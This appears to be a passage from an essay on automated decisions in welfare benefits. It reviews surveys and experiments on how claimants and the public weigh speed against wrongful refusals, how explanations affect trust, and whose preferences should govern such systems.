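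The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that the backlog affected 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 receiving supplementary help, with some overlap between the groups. Staff had to go through 51,000 files one by one to get those figures, because the ministry's reports could not readily show whose payments it had suspended due to its own delay. A legal duty to record the reason for each suspension, and to publish monthly totals of those later reversed, might have exposed both problems by June.

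## What would claimants trade for speed?

Laws on automated decisions mostly leave officials to judge how much extra error a faster service is worth. Officials rarely ask claimants, who wait for the money and go without it when the agency wrongly refuses them. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and the UK, many of whom were receiving benefits, about this trade-off.

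### Three surveys on waiting and wrongful refusals

Dong and colleagues had participants read about imaginary AI programs that decided benefit applications faster than public servants but wrongly refused more people. They varied the time saved and the number of extra refusals.

| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% | 50% |
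| Wait with public servants | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Time the program saves | 1–6 weeks | 0–3 weeks | 0–50% |
| Extra wrongful refusals | 5–30% | 0–20% | 0–50%, from a starting rate of 30% |

In the first two surveys, participants rated each combination from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). In the third, they chose between two AI programs 30 times, so their answers show which program they preferred but not whether they wanted one at all.

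For each week saved, participants would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals in the first US survey and 5 points more in the UK survey. The full wait was eight weeks in the US survey and four in the UK one, so in both countries participants would accept about ten points more to halve it. The difference per week therefore doesn't show that people in the UK were more impatient. Participants may have been thinking about the proportion of the wait saved rather than imagining a particular number of weeks without money.

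Claimants were less willing than other people to let the program decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the US and 5.7 in the UK. These gaps are modest and do not show that claimants reject AI outright. UK participants overall leaned slightly towards public servants (45.4 on the scale) even when the program was just as fast and accurate.

In the third survey, claimants gave wrongful refusals nearly as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much. This difference is more surprising, because people who depend on the money might be expected to care more about delays. Careless answers probably do not explain it, since they should have reduced both weights by a similar proportion. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise.

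Some participants had to answer as if they belonged to the other group. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points in the first US survey and 4.2 in the UK, although UK participants earned an extra 3p for each prediction within five points of the true average. Non-claimants who knew a claimant, had claimed other benefits or expected to claim in future were not noticeably more accurate. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the US but by only 0.9 in the UK, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero.

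Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand other people's views better than other people understand theirs. The UK results support this well. The first US survey is weaker evidence because the two groups made errors of similar size. In the third survey, claimants predicted fairly well how much non-claimants care about speed but misjudged how much they care about accuracy.

Some participants in the UK survey were also told that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release on the study, mentions a slight increase in trust, which the published analysis of preferences does not support. Participants may have thought an appeal would come too late to help claimants pay the rent, but they were not asked.

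### Four weeks sooner for three more refusals

Suppose 100 people apply for a benefit and all of them qualify. Public servants would decide in eight weeks and wrongly refuse 30 applicants. A program would decide in four weeks but wrongly refuse 33.

In the third survey, halving the wait raised the chance that claimants would choose a program by 11 percentage points, while increasing wrongful refusals from 30% to 33% of qualified applicants lowered it by 12. Claimants would therefore accept about three more wrongful refusals per hundred qualified applicants in exchange for half the wait. Among non-claimants, halving the wait raised the chance by 19 points, enough to offset nearly five more wrongful refusals per hundred.

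These numbers depend on whether "10% more" means a relative increase or percentage points. The third survey specified that 10% more wrongful refusals would raise the rate from 30% to 33%. The first two gave no starting rate, and Dong and colleagues treat the increase as percentage points. On that reading, people would accept ten more wrongful refusals per hundred applicants, rather than three, in exchange for half the wait.

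The surveys can show how people weigh speed against accuracy, and how groups differ, under conditions the researchers control, but the answers do not amount to consent. Participants earned less than £2 for judging imaginary programs, and nobody lost a benefit as a result. To consent to a faster but less accurate decision, Ruth would need to know how often the agency's actual system was wrong and be free to refuse it.

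### Surveys about benefits

Tomlinson, Halliday and colleagues asked a similar question, without mentioning AI, in *Trade-offs in Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit* (2025). For their study, YouGov surveyed 2,093 current and former Universal Credit claimants in March 2025. Participants imagined reporting a change in their circumstances. The agency could decide within 24 hours with a "moderate" chance of a payment error, or take a month with a "very low" chance.

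Overall, 56% chose the slower decision and 44% chose the faster one. Among people whose disability or health problem limited them a lot, 62% chose the slower one. But "moderate" could mean 5% to one person and 30% to another, and the error might be an overpayment rather than a missing payment. The researchers also weighted the sample to match UK adults, so it may not represent claimants.

A second question described a claimant called Sarah, who had missed an appointment and explained why. Although others in similar circumstances had been penalised, 68% of participants preferred an official to use discretion and waive her penalty, while 32% thought it more acceptable to penalise her for consistency. This counts against the view that uniform treatment is a strength of software, though participants might have answered differently if they had imagined being one of the penalised claimants.

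An earlier study by the same group, *Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit*, may help explain why claimants in the American survey gave speed so little weight. It drew on a survey of 1,514 claimants and 50 interviews to identify five qualities that shape whether people find the service fair: prompt help, clear procedures, attention to individual circumstances, respectful treatment and consistent rules. A survey that offers only speed and accuracy cannot measure how much people care about being listened to.

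The general public has similar worries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. Fifty-nine percent were concerned about using AI to assess eligibility for benefits, up from 44% two years earlier, although the two samples differed somewhat. Among Black respondents, 71% were concerned. But 47% of the public thought this use would be beneficial, most often because it would be faster and easier. Only 18% had heard of it, so many people were probably forming an opinion as they answered.

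For AI decisions in general, 62% of respondents wanted an explanation every time, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more than explanation. Most said a way to appeal would make them more comfortable, although adding one had no clear effect in the UK experiment. People may value being able to appeal and still not want the program.

Experiments that force a choice can give very different results from direct questions. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* describes two studies in which more than 3,000 Germans chose between algorithms for predicting burglaries or skin cancer. They readily gave up transparency for small gains in effectiveness. The researchers argue that people often cannot report accurately how much they value each feature when they don't have to give anything up. This is a good reason to doubt that the 62% figure measures what people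 would give up for an explanation. But unlike a more accurate cancer test, which directly benefits the patient, a more effective fraud model can do nothing for the claimants it scores.

### Explanations can raise trust without being right

If people trust decisions more when they get an explanation, agencies have a practical reason to provide one. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested this in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* with two imaginary cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The experiments compared two kinds of transparency, outside access to the algorithm and an explanation for the person affected. Explanation had the larger effect on trust, and some of that trust extended to the official involved. The effects were inconsistent across the two cases, so they may not apply to every benefit decision.

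*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the research in China. The entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* in FORRT's catalogue of replications records a mixed outcome, in which explanations again increased trust but access to the algorithm also mattered.

Information can also reduce trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave about 1,200 people in the UK short descriptions of how government handles tax, welfare and bail. Reading about the benefits of AI raised average trust in government to 3.71, compared with 3.21 after reading about human officials. It also increased people's sense of losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. When the description added that AI was opaque and raised privacy concerns, that sense of losing control rose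 to 5.43, and trust fell below its level for human officials.

An agency would be wrong to conclude from the experiment that it should advertise the speed and keep quiet about the opacity. The experiment measured how people react to a description, and hiding a system's faults does not make the system easier to check. Wuttke and colleagues expect early enthusiasm to fade as people learn more, but their experiment could not track opinions over time because participants read everything in one sitting.

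Trust may also depend little on an explanation's content. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments suggesting that people may trust a recommendation more just because the government has tried to explain it. If the same is true of benefits, a polite letter that gives Ruth the wrong reason could reassure her as much as an accurate one, and she might then accept a refusal that she should have challenged.

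A better test would measure what people do with an explanation. An agency could send one group of refused applicants a bare refusal and another group a full explanation, then have independent staff check every case. A useful explanation should lead more of the wrongly refused applicants to appeal and fewer of the correctly refused. If it reduced appeals equally among both, it would have made people more trusting without helping them recognise a mistake.

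### Interviews with people under review

Survey participants usually have to imagine the process they are asked about, but Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 Universal Credit claimants who had been through a Targeted Case Review, in which staff recheck an existing award. This is the first empirical study of the scheme. They conclude that the claimants' experiences raise significant questions about whether the scheme can keep its process fair as it expands.

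Interviews can reveal problems that a survey designer would not think to ask about. If several people describe the same confusing request for documents, researchers can then survey a larger sample to find out how many others received it. Interviews with 22 people cannot show how common a problem is in a scheme that had reviewed more than a million claims by the end of the 2024–25 financial year, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). Interviews about the scheme as a whole also cannot isolate the effect of the model that DWP is testing to select claims for it.

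Early in the scheme, Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues argued in *Targeted case reviews* (2023) that fair process also serves the department, because the reviews need to keep their legitimacy. That is plausible, but it depends on who has to see the reviews as legitimate. Most voters will never have a review, and they may be satisfied with a process that claimants find unfair.

### Whose preferences should decide?

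In the earlier example, the faster program would pay 67 of the 100 qualified applicants four weeks sooner, saving them 268 weeks in total. Suppose the three additional people it wrongly refused won their appeals, but got their money 26 weeks later than they would have from public servants. Together they would wait 78 weeks longer. The program would save more than three times as many weeks as it added, but all the added waiting would fall on three households, which could lose their homes after half a year without the benefit.

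A national poll would give little weight to claimants' views on whether this is acceptable. In the first US survey, claimants made up a fifth of the sample, and their average differed from non-claimants' by 5.9 points. The overall average was therefore about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average but 4.7 from the claimants'. Dong told the Max Planck Society that policymakers make a "dangerous assumption" when they take average opinion to represent everyone affected.

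Non-claimants still have a legitimate say. Taxpayers fund the benefit, so it is reasonable for voters to decide how much to spend on caseworkers and how many overpayments to tolerate. But once they have set the budget, the choice between longer waits and more wrongful refusals hardly affects most of them, so claimants have a much stronger case for making it. The budget and this choice are not entirely separate, because more staff might reduce both delays and errors. A survey that makes people choose between delays and errors assumes a fixed budget.

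Agencies should not impose the majority's preference on every claimant either. In the UK survey, 44% preferred the quick decision, and some of them may have had no savings to live on for a month. Agencies could sometimes let people choose between a fast automated decision and a slower one by a caseworker. This would not work for fraud checks, because cheats would choose whichever was easier to fool. Other claimants' preferences also cannot override Ruth's right to reasons and a hearing, which exists to protect her when denying it would be cheaper or quicker for everyone else.

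Public consultation can at least give people time to think. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reports that 52% of respondents wanted government to consult the public before introducing AI in public services, while one in five would leave the decision to experts. It also reports on workshops about Magic Notes, a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings for social workers, where 74% of participants thought after discussion that the benefits outweighed the risks. Only 13% had been satisfied with existing social care, so participants may have been comparing the tool with a service they thought was poor.

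Surveys of current claimants also miss many of the people with the most at stake. Dong and colleagues counted people in the UK as claimants if they were receiving Universal Credit, so they would have counted someone wrongly refused the benefit as a non-claimant, if that person took part at all. Agencies could find some of these people through records of successful appeals and ask how much they valued the shorter wait.
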